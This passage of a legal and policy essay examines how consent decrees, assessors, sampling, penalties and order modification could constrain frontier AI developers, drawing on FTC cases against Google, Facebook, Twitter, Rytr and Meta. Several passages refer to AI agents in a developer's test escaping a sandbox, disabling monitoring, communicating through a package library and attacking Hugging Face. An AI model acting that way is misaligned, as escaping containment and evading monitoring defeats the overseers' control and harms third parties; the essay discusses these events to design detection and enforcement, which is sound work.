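A company can also file an inaccurate report in good faith. In January 2009 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, accused Microsoft of harming other browsers by bundling Internet Explorer with Windows. That December Microsoft promised to show European users a screen where they could choose a competing browser. The Commission made the promise binding for five years and left Microsoft to monitor its own compliance.

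The choice screen appeared in March 2010. From May 2011, it was missing on computers that came with a large update, Windows 7 Service Pack 1. Microsoft blamed engineers who had not updated the code that determined which computers should display the screen. In December 2011, Microsoft reported to the Commission that it was complying.

In the summer of 2012, outsiders told the European Commission that Microsoft was not showing some Windows users the browser choice screen it had promised, and Microsoft confirmed this when asked. About 15 million users had not seen the screen over some 14 months. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine for a broken commitment of this kind. Joaquín Almunia, the competition commissioner, conceded that the Commission had been naive to let the company monitor itself.

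Microsoft seems to have believed its December report, but nobody there had checked whether the choice screen still appeared. An official in Brussels could have checked by buying a new computer and turning it on. Competitors also had evidence, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, later calculated that its daily downloads through the screen had fallen by 63%.

A settlement can reduce this risk by making the company describe the test behind each statement of compliance. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to report that it had started, say, 200 computers with the latest version of Windows and seen the browser choice screen on all of them. An engineer running that test in 2011 would have found the fault within an hour. An AI developer's reports need this detail even more, because outsiders can't see its tests.

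### How many records an assessor has to check

An assessor can't read every record at a large developer, so it will usually take a sample. Suppose that 1% of test runs break a rule and the assessor picks runs at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that *n* picks include at least one breach is therefore

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If the assessor checks 50 runs, the chance of finding a breach is about 39%, so the assessor will probably find nothing. With 300 runs, the chance is about 95%. The table gives the same calculation for rarer breaches, assuming that the developer has far more runs than the assessor checks.

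| Share of runs that break the rule | 50 runs checked | 300 runs checked | 3,000 runs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

For each tenfold drop in the breach rate, the assessor has to check about ten times as many runs to have the same chance of finding a breach. A small clean sample is weak evidence of compliance, because a developer that broke the rule in almost 6% of its runs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing a check of 50 runs.

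These figures hold only if the assessor recognizes every breach it sees. If it overlooks half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 300 runs falls from 95% to 78%.

Incomplete records are a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs broke the rule, and 80 of those 100 left no record. The remaining 9,920 records contain only 20 breaches, so an assessor who samples 300 of them has only about a 46% chance of finding one. If all 100 are missing, no sample of any size will find a breach. Records of AI tests are unlikely to go missing at random, because an agent that breaks out of a sandbox may also switch off the monitoring. Before sampling, the assessor should therefore check the log against chip use, as a technical committee would, and treat each unexplained difference as a possible breach.

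Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare disasters. It works well in accounting, where a few small errors that the auditor misses hardly change the total. But if one of 10,000 runs ends in an attack on another company, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. The assessor would have to check 9,500 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

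Software can do that first pass by searching every run for a few warning signs, such as an unapproved connection, a disabled alarm or a gap in the log. People can then examine each run it flags. The assessor should also read a random sample of the unflagged runs to learn how much the software misses. A sample of a few hundred is usually enough to check whether staff performed routine duties, such as the ten security checks an engineer must complete before a test.

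### Terms for an assessor at an AI developer

A report every two years would come too late to prevent much. Facebook learned of the data sale in late 2015, and PwC's report on that period is dated April 2017. At OpenAI, 44 days passed between the agents' first internet access and the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor would have to review the test logs at least monthly to have a reasonable chance of intervening in time.

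Gray describes several orders that gave the government more control over the person checking. After Upromise, a college savings service, submitted assessments that the FTC considered too narrow, the agency required its approval of their scope and design. In its case against Herbalife, a seller of nutrition products, it gained the power to dismiss the auditor and to review the auditor's work plan and budget. An order against Consumer Portfolio Services, a car lender, gave FTC staff access to the monitor's working papers. An AI decree could combine these powers in wording such as this:

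1. The company shall propose three assessors that have done no other work for it in the past two years. The attorney general shall choose one or reject all three.
2. The assessor shall test compliance with the duties in this decree, under a work plan that the attorney general has approved. It shall not substitute criteria that the company has written.
3. Before each review, the company shall give the assessor a list of every escape, disabled alarm and internal safety complaint it knows of, including those at its subsidiaries.
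4. The assessor shall send its full report to the attorney general and the company on the same day. The attorney general may inspect its working papers and question its staff.
5. A favorable report is not a defense to a claim that the company has broken this decree.

The third paragraph would have required Facebook to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica. Leaving a known incident off the list would itself be a breach, and the state could prove it with a single dated email showing that the company knew about the incident.

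The company would still pay the assessor, which might be lenient in the hope of being hired again. A single three-year term, followed by a two-year ban on working for the company, would remove most of that temptation. These limits would also discourage the big accounting and consulting firms from applying, since a leading AI developer could be worth far more to them as an ordinary client.

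## Penalizing a broken order

An assessor or a technical committee can report a breach but can't punish one. The government normally needs a judge to do that, and the amount it can win depends heavily on whether an order was already in force when the company misbehaved. The FTC has accused Google, Facebook and Twitter of breaking their privacy orders. They settled for penalties equal to about four hours of revenue for Google, 11 days for Twitter and 33 days for Facebook.

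### Why a first violation costs so little

The FTC accused Scott Tucker and his companies of deceptive payday lending. A trial judge barred Tucker from further violations and ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The judge relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the payment order. It reasoned that an injunction governs future conduct and that Section 13(b) does not mention money.

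The FTC can still collect money for a first violation, but the process is slow. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the agency must first win an order in its own administrative proceeding, then sue in federal court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". Few containment failures would meet that test. A developer that runs dangerous agents in a weak sandbox may be reckless, but it is not obviously dishonest unless it also lied about the sandbox.

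The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a written decision. This helps little with AI containment because the agency has few decisions to cite. State law gives enforcers more power, since California can seek civil penalties for a first violation.

A first FTC case against a developer would therefore mainly produce an order. The order matters because it makes the next violation expensive, and *AMG Capital* did not limit the FTC's power to seek penalties for violating an order.

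### Counting the violations

A company that breaks a final FTC order owes up to $53,088 for each violation, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Congress originally set the maximum at $10,000, and the FTC normally raises it every year for inflation. The 2025 maximum still applies because a government shutdown left agencies without October 2025 price data, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

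A developer with quarterly revenue of $17 billion takes in about $185 million a day, so it would take in enough to cover one maximum penalty in 25 seconds. As under California law, the total penalty depends on the number of violations counted.

A court may count each message to the public as a separate violation. Reader's Digest mailed simulated checks and bonds to promote its sweepstakes after accepting a consent order that prohibited such material. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Reader's Digest Association Inc*, the trial judge counted 17,940,521 violations, one for each letter. The penalty was $1.75 million, or about ten cents a letter.

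If a company keeps failing to obey an order, each day counts as a separate offense under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A congressional committee explained that antitrust law needed a similar rule because, without daily penalties, a company could ignore an order to undo a merger "after the mere payment of a $5,000 fine" (quoted in *United States v. Papercraft Corporation*, 1975).

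Counting violations by the day does not guarantee a large penalty either. LexBlog describes a case in which the defendants knowingly violated an FTC order for 784 days. The maximum penalty was $16,000 a day, or about $12.5 million in total, but the judge imposed $3.5 million, or about $4,500 a day. At today's rate, the maximum for a full year of violations would be $19.4 million for each duty the company ignored, an amount our example developer takes in every two and a half hours.

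It can also be unclear when a violation ends. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975), a baking company had agreed not to acquire other bakeries without the FTC's approval and then acquired some. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the breach continued for as long as the company kept them, so the penalty ran daily. An AI decree should specify when a violation ends. If it forbids a developer only to "release" an untested model, the developer will argue that it broke the decree once, on the day of the release, whereas a ban on "releasing or keeping available" such a model would make each further day the model stayed available a new violation.

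Drafters need to take the same care in defining how an order counts violations when a model escapes. If OpenAI had been under an FTC order that made each of the 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face a violation, the maximum penalty would have been $934 million, compared with $53,088 if the order had counted the whole attack as one violation.

### Contempt of court

A civil penalty punishes a breach that may already be over. A judge uses civil contempt mainly to make a company comply, or to compensate the people it harmed. For example, a judge might fine a developer $1 million a day until it hands over a missing log. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, and the prosecution must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt.

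This distinction limits a judge's power to impose large fines. During a miners' strike in Virginia in 1989, a judge announced that the union would pay $100,000 for each violent breach of an injunction and $20,000 for each nonviolent one. The fines came to more than $64 million. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was a criminal punishment, so the union had a right to a jury trial. A developer could raise the same objection if a judge fined it for each past escape. Coercive fines work best for duties that the developer can still perform, such as turning a monitor back on.

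Contempt also requires that a court issued the order. Facebook's current terms appear in both a court order and an FTC order, so the agency has a choice of remedies. In the transcript of the FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing/Oral Argument* (2024), a commissioner asks how the agency should respond if it thinks the company has violated those terms, and the company's lawyer names contempt and civil penalties.

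The parties can save time by agreeing in advance on the penalty for a breach. Many environmental decrees contain "stipulated penalties", which are fixed sums for each day that a company misses a deadline or exceeds a pollution limit. The government still has to prove the breach but doesn't have to argue about the amount. A company that has agreed to the penalties would probably also find it harder to object as the miners' union did.

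### Google's four hours

Google's order dates from October 2011. It barred the company from misrepresenting how much control users had over their information.

For several months in 2011 and 2012, Google placed advertising cookies, small files that track people across websites, on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser. It had told these users that Safari's default settings would block the cookies. According to the FTC, Google used an exception in those settings to place one temporary cookie, which then let it place the others. Inside Privacy's *FTC approves $22.5 million consent decree to settle charges* notes that a *Wall Street Journal* article brought the practice to public attention in February 2012. In August, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order, but denied that it had violated the order.

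The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog asked the court to reject the settlement. It argued that at the maximum of $16,000 per violation, the penalty would exceed $3 billion even if only one Safari user in a thousand had seen the false statement. It also objected that Google could keep the information it had collected. Judge Susan Illston still approved the settlement in November 2012, in the *Order Approving Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2012).

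Illston's order lists five factors for setting a penalty: the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, the need to take away the benefits of the violation, and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. The FTC had not alleged that users lost money or that the cookies earned Google much. The penalty may therefore have been larger than Google's gain, even though it equaled about four hours of Google's 2012 revenue, which Google (2014) reported as $50.2 billion.

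### Facebook's 33 days

Facebook's order became final in August 2012. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had continued to share data about users' friends with app developers, in some cases until 2018, while misleading users about how to prevent it. Facebook also allegedly used phone numbers people had provided for account security to target advertising. In March 2018 newspapers revealed the scale of the Cambridge Analytica affair, and the FTC confirmed it was investigating. The Justice Department sued in July 2019, seven years after the order (*Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 2024), and Facebook settled the same day for $5 billion.

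The commissioners approved the deal three to two. Rohit Chopra dissented because the settlement left Facebook's business model intact and released its executives from liability for past violations. He argued that the company might have gained more from its conduct than it would pay. Rebecca Slaughter, who also dissented, thought the penalty was too small to deter Facebook. She would have taken both the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to court.

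The majority, Joseph Simons, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, answered that the settlement should be compared with what the FTC could have won at trial. They thought a judge would have been highly unlikely to impose a penalty anywhere near $5 billion, which was more than 200 times Google's penalty. They also doubted that a judge would have reorganized how the company managed privacy, as the settlement did. A trial would have taken years, and Facebook's users would have had no new protection in the meantime.

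The majority was probably right that the FTC could not have won more, but the dissent also had a point, because $5 billion may still have been too little to deter another breach. Facebook (2020) reported revenue of $55.8 billion for 2018, so the penalty equaled about 33 days of revenue, or 83 days of profit, from that year. Revenue still grew by 27% in 2019. Facebook's share price rose on the day the press reported the deal, though investors had been expecting a penalty of up to $5 billion since April.

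### Twitter's 11 days

Twitter accepted its order in 2011, after hackers twice gained administrative control of its systems in 2009. One hacker sent a fake message from Barack Obama's account. The order barred Twitter from misleading users about how it protected their private information.

From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and also used this information to target advertising. More than 140 million people provided one or the other. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and said it had been unintentional. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, about a dollar for each of those users. The penalty equaled about 11 days of Twitter's 2021 revenue, which was $5.08 billion according to Local 10's *Twitter posts loss for 2021 but stock up on share buyback* (2022).

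| | Google | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | October 2011 | August 2012 | March 2011 |
| Conduct | 2011–2012 | 2012–2018 | 2013–2019 |
| Public discovery | February 2012 | March 2018 | October 2019 |
| Penalty agreed | August 2012 | July 2019 | May 2022 |
| Amount | $22.5 million | $5 billion | $150 million |
| Revenue in a stated year | $50.2 billion (2012) | $55.8 billion (2018) | $5.08 billion (2021) |
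| Penalty as time | 4 hours | 33 days | 11 days |

The press exposed two of these breaches and Twitter disclosed the third, so none first became public through an assessor's report. The penalties came 6 to 31 months later.

### When a penalty deters

When the FTC announced Google's penalty, its chairman, Jon Leibowitz, warned that companies that break orders will pay "many times what it would have cost to comply". That would deter a company that expected to be caught every time. A company that expects to get away with some breaches will also weigh the odds, as the economist Gary Becker argued in 1968. A penalty deters such a company only if

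*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the government catches and penalizes the breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the company gains.

Suppose our developer, with its $185 million a day, skips a required safety test and releases a model 30 days early. If the new model adds a tenth to its revenue during those days, the company gains

0.1 × $185 million × 30 = $555 million.

If the government has a one-in-four chance of catching the breach, the penalty has to exceed $2.2 billion, or 12 days of revenue. At the FTC's current maximum penalty per violation, that would take about 41,800 violations. The next table shows how likely detection would have to be if the developer's penalty were the same share of its revenue as each of the three companies' penalties was of theirs.

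| Penalty as large as | Amount for this developer | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Google's (4 hours) | $31 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| Twitter's (11 days) | $2.0 billion | 27% |
| Facebook's (33 days) | $6.1 billion | 9% |

Better monitoring can therefore replace some of the penalty. If a technical committee raised the chance of detection from 25% to 75%, the necessary penalty would fall from $2.2 billion to $740 million. That is a strong argument for funding inspectors, especially where the law caps the fine.

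Delay raises the penalty needed to deter a breach. If the developer can earn 10% a year on its money and expects to pay three years after the breach, the penalty has to be about $3 billion. A fixed sum also matters less to a company that has grown in the meantime, so a decree should tie penalties to revenue at the time of payment.

The example treats revenue as gain, although serving extra customers costs money, and it leaves out legal fees, private lawsuits and embarrassment. Correcting for these would lower the necessary penalty. But the example also assumes that the company's gain ends after 30 days and that the company could pay for any harm it caused. Both assumptions are doubtful for a frontier developer.

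### Lasting leads and permanent harm

Some customers who switch to the first company with a better model will stay. If the early release wins our developer an extra 2% of revenue for three years, it gains about $4.1 billion. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $16 billion, or 88 days of revenue, to deter the release. A developer that believes a short lead could decide who dominates the industry might accept almost any fine, because it would expect to pay it from later profits.

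A fine can also deter too little when the harm could exceed what the company is worth. For example, a developer worth $500 billion might plan a test with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A better sandbox would remove the risk for $7 billion. Since the expected damage is $10 billion, the sandbox is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it has, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. On a purely financial calculation, it would skip the sandbox even if it were certain to be held liable for all the damage.

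Financial penalties also can't undo some harms. If thieves copy a model's weights, a penalty won't retrieve the copies, nor will it bring back people killed by a weapon that a model helped design. In the Google case, the court could at least order the company to disable the cookies. To prevent irreversible harms, a decree needs remedies that take effect while the company is still preparing a test or a release.

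### Remedies other than money

| Remedy | Can it act before harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Executive certification | Yes, if the executive must sign before a test or release | The executive may honestly not know of a problem |
| Deletion of a model | Only if the breach surfaces before anyone misuses the model | Copies may survive |
| Stop on tests or releases | Yes, if an early warning triggers it | A false alarm is expensive |
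| Daily coercive fine | Yes, if it enforces a missing precaution | It can't undo a completed breach |

A corporate fine falls on shareholders rather than on the managers who decide whether to skip a test. Personal certification gives those managers something to lose. Under Facebook's 2020 order, Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must separately certify every quarter that the privacy program complies, and every year that the company complies with the order as a whole. A knowingly false certificate exposes the signer to civil and criminal penalties.

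The main benefit of such a certificate is that a cautious executive will ask subordinates for evidence before signing it. A yearly certificate would do little to prevent a dangerous test next week, so an AI decree could require one before each high-risk test and each release, and name the facts that the executive must check. An executive could honestly sign a general statement that "the company is in compliance" without knowing that it was false. In 2011, for example, Microsoft mistakenly reported that its browser choice screen was working.

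Deletion takes away what a company gained by breaking the law. The FTC used it in 2021 against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had led users to believe that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. Everalbum used some of the photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Chopra called this a course correction, because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

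Having to delete a frontier model would hurt a developer far more than most fines, since it would lose what it spent on training and perhaps its lead. But the Everalbum remedy fits models that were built unlawfully. A model that escapes from a badly run test may have been trained properly, and a judge would probably see deletion as excessive. Deletion is easier to justify if the decree forbids a certain kind of training run and the developer does it anyway. Even then, the order should cover copies and any later models trained on the deleted model's answers, since those models could preserve much of what it had learned.

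A halt on releases addresses a market lead more directly. If a company gained 30 days by skipping a test and had a one-in-four chance of being caught, a halt of more than 120 days would remove the advantage on average. The calculation doesn't depend on how much each day is worth, so the government doesn't have to estimate the company's profits. Because the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, the halt should also cover tests and internal use, with an exception for security repairs.

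Large enough daily fines can make a company install a missing safeguard before anyone is hurt. In July 2006 the European Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day, for failing to document its protocols, and threatened to double the daily rate. EU competition law allows daily fines of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For our developer, that limit would be more than $9 million a day, about 174 times the FTC's maximum for a continuing violation.

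An American decree could reach similar amounts by agreement. The following terms build on the earlier draft clauses about escapes, and their numbers are again invented:

1. Before each test of a covered model, the executive in charge of research shall certify in writing that staff have completed the required security checks, and shall list every escape in the past 30 days.
2. For each day that a required log, report or certificate is late, the company shall pay 1% of its average daily revenue in the latest quarter.
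3. After an escape of more than 15 minutes, the company shall stop all tests on the affected systems. It may resume after 14 days if it has explained the cause to the technical committee and the repaired system has passed an unannounced drill. Either side may ask the court to shorten or extend the stop.
4. If the company releases a model in breach of this decree, it shall withdraw the model for four times as long as the model was available.

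The second paragraph would cost our developer $1.85 million a day, which is small compared with its revenue but 35 times the FTC's maximum daily penalty. The fourth paragraph is the harshest, and a company would probably accept it only if the decree also gave it a quick way to ask a judge whether a planned release was allowed.

The third paragraph could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it would have required OpenAI to stop its tests more than six weeks before the attack began. But it would have worked only if somebody had recognized the escape and told the people who ran the tests. An executive who had to sign a list of escapes before every test in June would have had a personal reason to question the team that had noticed the message board.

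## Keeping an order in force as technology and governments change

A duty to stop testing after an escape helps only while the order containing it is in force and the order's definitions still fit the company's models. The third draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would miss a dangerous model if developers learned to train one with fewer. The company might also go bankrupt, or a new government might release it from the order. The negotiators should therefore settle in advance who can change the order, on what grounds and how quickly.

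### How a court changes a decree

For sixty years, a company that wanted relief from a federal decree had to show a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions, the standard set in the meatpackers' case, *United States v. Swift & Co.* (1932). The U.S. Supreme Court relaxed that standard in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with one inmate per cell. The number of inmates outgrew the plans, and in 1989 the sheriff, Robert Rufo, asked to put two inmates in some cells. The trial judge refused, partly because the increase was neither new nor unforeseen. The Supreme Court told the judge to reconsider under a more flexible test.

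Under *Rufo*, a party that wants to change a consent decree must first show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. A change in the facts counts if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree as written would harm the public interest. The proposed change must also be "suitably tailored" to the new circumstances. A party ordinarily can't rely on events it actually expected when it signed.

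That last rule is a problem for AI decrees, because everyone who signs one today expects models to improve. If a state asked the court two years later to change the decree because models had become far more capable, the developer could answer that the state had expected this. The state would have a stronger argument if it cited a specific surprise, such as agents using a package library as a message board.

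A court can also make a decree stricter. United Shoe Machinery dominated the market for shoemaking machines, and a 1953 decree required the company and the government to report about a decade later on whether competition had returned. The government reported that competition had not returned and asked for a breakup. The trial judge thought he lacked the power to order one, but the Supreme Court held in 1968 that he could go further if the decree had failed to achieve its purpose. That decree followed a trial, so a judge might be more reluctant to tighten terms that a company had accepted in a settlement.

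California sued OpenAI in state court, where a judge may modify an injunction if the facts or the law have materially changed, or if doing so would serve "the ends of justice". This standard is looser than the *Rufo* test and would help whichever side wanted the change.

### The dispute over Meta's 2020 order

The FTC says it can change its own orders without a judge. Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets it reopen an order, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if changed facts, changed law or the public interest require it. The company can then appeal to a federal court.

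The FTC tried to use this power in May 2023. It alleged that Meta's privacy program was ineffective, that the company had misled users about which apps could still receive their data, and that children using Messenger Kids could talk to contacts their parents had not approved. The FTC proposed halting new products until the assessor was satisfied and strictly limiting how Meta could use data from children and teenagers.

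Meta replied that only a court could change the settlement. The dispute arose because the 2020 settlement consisted of two documents. A five-page court order required Facebook to pay $5 billion and consent to a new FTC order. The privacy duties were in the FTC order, which the parties attached to the court order as "Attachment A". Nobody had specified whether the attachment was part of the court's order.

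| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The FTC proposes stricter terms, and Meta asks Judge Timothy Kelly to stop the agency |
| November 2023 | Kelly rules that he has no power over the FTC's order, and Meta files a second suit on constitutional grounds |
| March 2024 | Judge Randolph Moss refuses to halt the FTC in the second suit, and the D.C. Circuit refuses in both |
| January 2025 | The FTC rejects Meta's arguments about the agency's authority |
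| May 2025 | The D.C. Circuit reverses Kelly's ruling |
| June 2025 | Moss pauses the constitutional case |
| August to December 2025 | The trial court pauses the first case |
| February to May 2026 | Both sides file new briefs in the first case |

Meta's first attempts to halt the FTC failed. Moss called its claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak", according to Claims Journal (2024). The D.C. Circuit also refused to halt the FTC, writing that "there is no contract", only an administrative order.

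Meta's contract argument rested partly on a term left out of the 2020 order. When Facebook settled in 2011, it agreed that the FTC could modify the resulting order in the same way as any other. In a hearing transcript from the FTC (2024), Meta's lawyer, James Rouhandeh, argues that the parties must have left this term out intentionally, since they had carried over others.

The FTC answered that Section 5(b) covers every order the agency issues under that section, whether or not the order mentions it. It added that the 2011 agreement was still in effect, because the parties had replaced the order but not the agreement behind it. The agency also distinguished interpreting an order from modifying it. Courts interpret an order much as they would a contract, but they can modify an order on grounds that contract law does not recognize.

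Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined the Democratic commissioners in rejecting Meta's arguments. A Republican who became FTC chairman the month he issued the statement, he wrote that modifying an order does not enforce it, even if the agency modifies it partly because the company broke it.

Four months later the D.C. Circuit ruled for Meta on the attachment, concluding that it was part of the court's order and that Kelly had kept jurisdiction over both. Judge Randolph (2025), in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.*, found the two documents ambiguous, so he looked at the opinion Kelly had written when he approved the settlement. Kelly had praised the "Stipulated Order" for its precise obligations and deadlines, all of which were in the attachment. He had also warned Facebook of harsher penalties if it broke the attached terms. The appeals court did not decide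 whether the FTC could still modify the terms by itself.

The trial court must now answer that question. The government still defends the agency's power, although the administration has changed since 2023. In April 2026 it argued that Meta had settled "against a statutory backdrop" that lets the FTC modify its own order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening of FTC proceedings* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told the judge at a hearing late in the year that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

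Both sides have a reasonable point. A company that pays $5 billion expects to know what else it must do, and if the agency can add a ban on new products three years later, the next company will pay less to settle. But if Meta is right, an order meant to last 20 years can become stricter only if the company agrees or a judge applies the *Rufo* test. The parties could have avoided the dispute with one sentence about who could change the privacy terms.

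By December 2026 the FTC's proposal was 43 months old and none of it had taken effect, and the courts had spent the last 18 of those months on which body may consider it. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task an AI model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, shortly before the D.C. Circuit ruled, and has since reached as much as 27 hours. These figures do not measure danger directly, because METR requires the model to succeed only half the time and mostly tests software work. Still, a safeguard designed for agents that can complete hour-long tasks could be badly out of date before the parties knew which body could consider a better one.

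### How quickly the FTC released Rytr

The same power under Section 5(b) can end an order. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions. The agency was to seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order Pursuant to White House AI Action Plan*. Five months later the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, the first company to benefit.

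The commission normally has five members but then had two, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* summarizes their reasons. The 2024 complaint had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive others. The two commissioners thought Rytr could be liable on that claim only if it had made a deceptive statement itself, sold an inherently deceptive tool, or had reason to know that customers were using the tool to deceive. They found that the complaint alleged none of these. The agency reasoned that, under the original theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones could have been held liable too.

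The complaint also included a claim that Rytr's service was unfair. The commissioners replied that the complaint contained no real evidence that the service had substantially injured consumers or was likely to, and that a tool that saves people effort benefits them.

The original complaint contains a partial answer. It alleged that Rytr's tool often invented specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. Invented details are of little use to someone writing an honest review. A pencil maker also doesn't write the customer's false advertisement, whereas Rytr's tool generated the text of the reviews. But the commissioners had a stronger argument about injury, because the complaint gave more evidence of what the tool could do than of whom it had hurt.

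A stronger criticism is that an order may not last once the commission's majority changes. Neither of the commissioners' main reasons depended on new facts about Rytr. A new majority had read the same complaint differently and had a new policy to apply, and the words "public interest" in Section 5(b) were broad enough to let it act. Hogan Lovells notes that the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

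Nobody was in a position to slow down the FTC's decision to end its order against Rytr. Rytr consented and gave up its procedural rights, as Alston & Bird explains, so it did not challenge the decision in court. A company can litigate for years when the FTC wants to make an order stricter, but it has every reason to agree when the agency wants to end one. The people whom the order protected are not parties to it.

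An order against a frontier developer might survive longer if it were based on broken promises. Inside Privacy reports that Ferguson prefers to use the FTC's established power over deception, for instance when a company misrepresents what its AI can do. An order based on a developer's false statement about monitoring would fit that policy, especially if the complaint set out the evidence and named the people harmed. An order based on what criminals might do with a model would be easier for a later commission to drop.

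### X Corp.'s attempt to end Twitter's order

Twitter's 2022 order was five months old when Elon Musk bought the company, later renamed X Corp. In July 2023 X Corp. asked a federal court in California to end or loosen the order and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk under oath. The company alleged that the FTC had overwhelmed it with demands since the purchase and had pressured its assessor, EY, to write a negative report.

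In November 2023, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused to change the terms of X Corp.'s settlement with the FTC. Like Facebook's, the settlement consisted of a short court order and separate FTC terms, and Hixson held that he had no authority to change the FTC terms. X Corp. could not easily use the D.C. Circuit's later ruling for Meta to reopen the question, because that court's decisions don't bind courts in California and its reasoning depended heavily on what Judge Kelly had written about Facebook's settlement.

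The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) does not list a case with X Corp. among the agency's civil penalty cases or the suits against the agency. X Corp. doesn't seem to have had a challenge pending in June 2026, though the report may omit some proceedings in cases that have ended in a judgment. As written, the order runs until 2042. Instead of going to court, X Corp. could petition the FTC, which must decide within 120 days. The Rytr decision suggests that a petition would be more promising.

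The order did have some effect under the new owner. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in 2024 that Musk had told staff to give outside journalists full access to Twitter's systems, but that longtime employees had stepped in to protect users' private information, which she credited to the order. An engineer at an AI company could likewise refuse a dangerous instruction more easily if a legal duty supported the refusal.

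### When a developer is sold or goes bankrupt

Musk bought the whole company, so its duties came with it. A buyer that takes only a company's assets may be free of those duties. Character.AI, which lets people chat with AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In late 2025, it had voluntarily stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18, but states warned that a buyer could reverse such protections. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

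In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that the service would continue and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. These terms would not by themselves stop the buyer from letting new users under 18 chat with the characters.

Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a government from enforcing safety rules, but it makes money harder to collect. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the head of a company that stored hazardous waste had signed a settlement promising to clean up its site. He didn't, a court appointed a receiver to take over the site, and he went bankrupt. Because the state was by then seeking money from him for the cleanup, the Supreme Court held that his duty had become a debt, which bankruptcy could cancel. An AI decree should therefore require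 the company to secure its models, not just to pay for the consequences if it doesn't.

A buyer could acquire a bankrupt frontier developer's model weights without hiring the staff who knew how to contain the models. A bankruptcy court can also sell assets free of many earlier claims. The decree should forbid any transfer of the weights, including a license, until the recipient has agreed in court to the same duties. The state would still have to appear in the bankruptcy case and ask the judge to include that condition in the sale, because creditors would want the highest price.

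### Federal efforts to override state law

A change of majority at the FTC doesn't threaten a state settlement, but the federal government may try to restrict what states can do. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome. An executive order can't by itself cancel a state statute or a state court's decree.

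Congress has much more power. In the summer of 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. If such a ban became law, a developer could ask a court to end a decree that depended on a blocked state law.

*System Federation No. 91 v. Wright* (1961) would support that request. A 1945 consent decree barred a railroad and its unions from discriminating against workers who refused to join a union. In 1951 Congress allowed contracts that required every worker to join. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have changed the decree to match the new law, even though the unions had agreed to the original terms.

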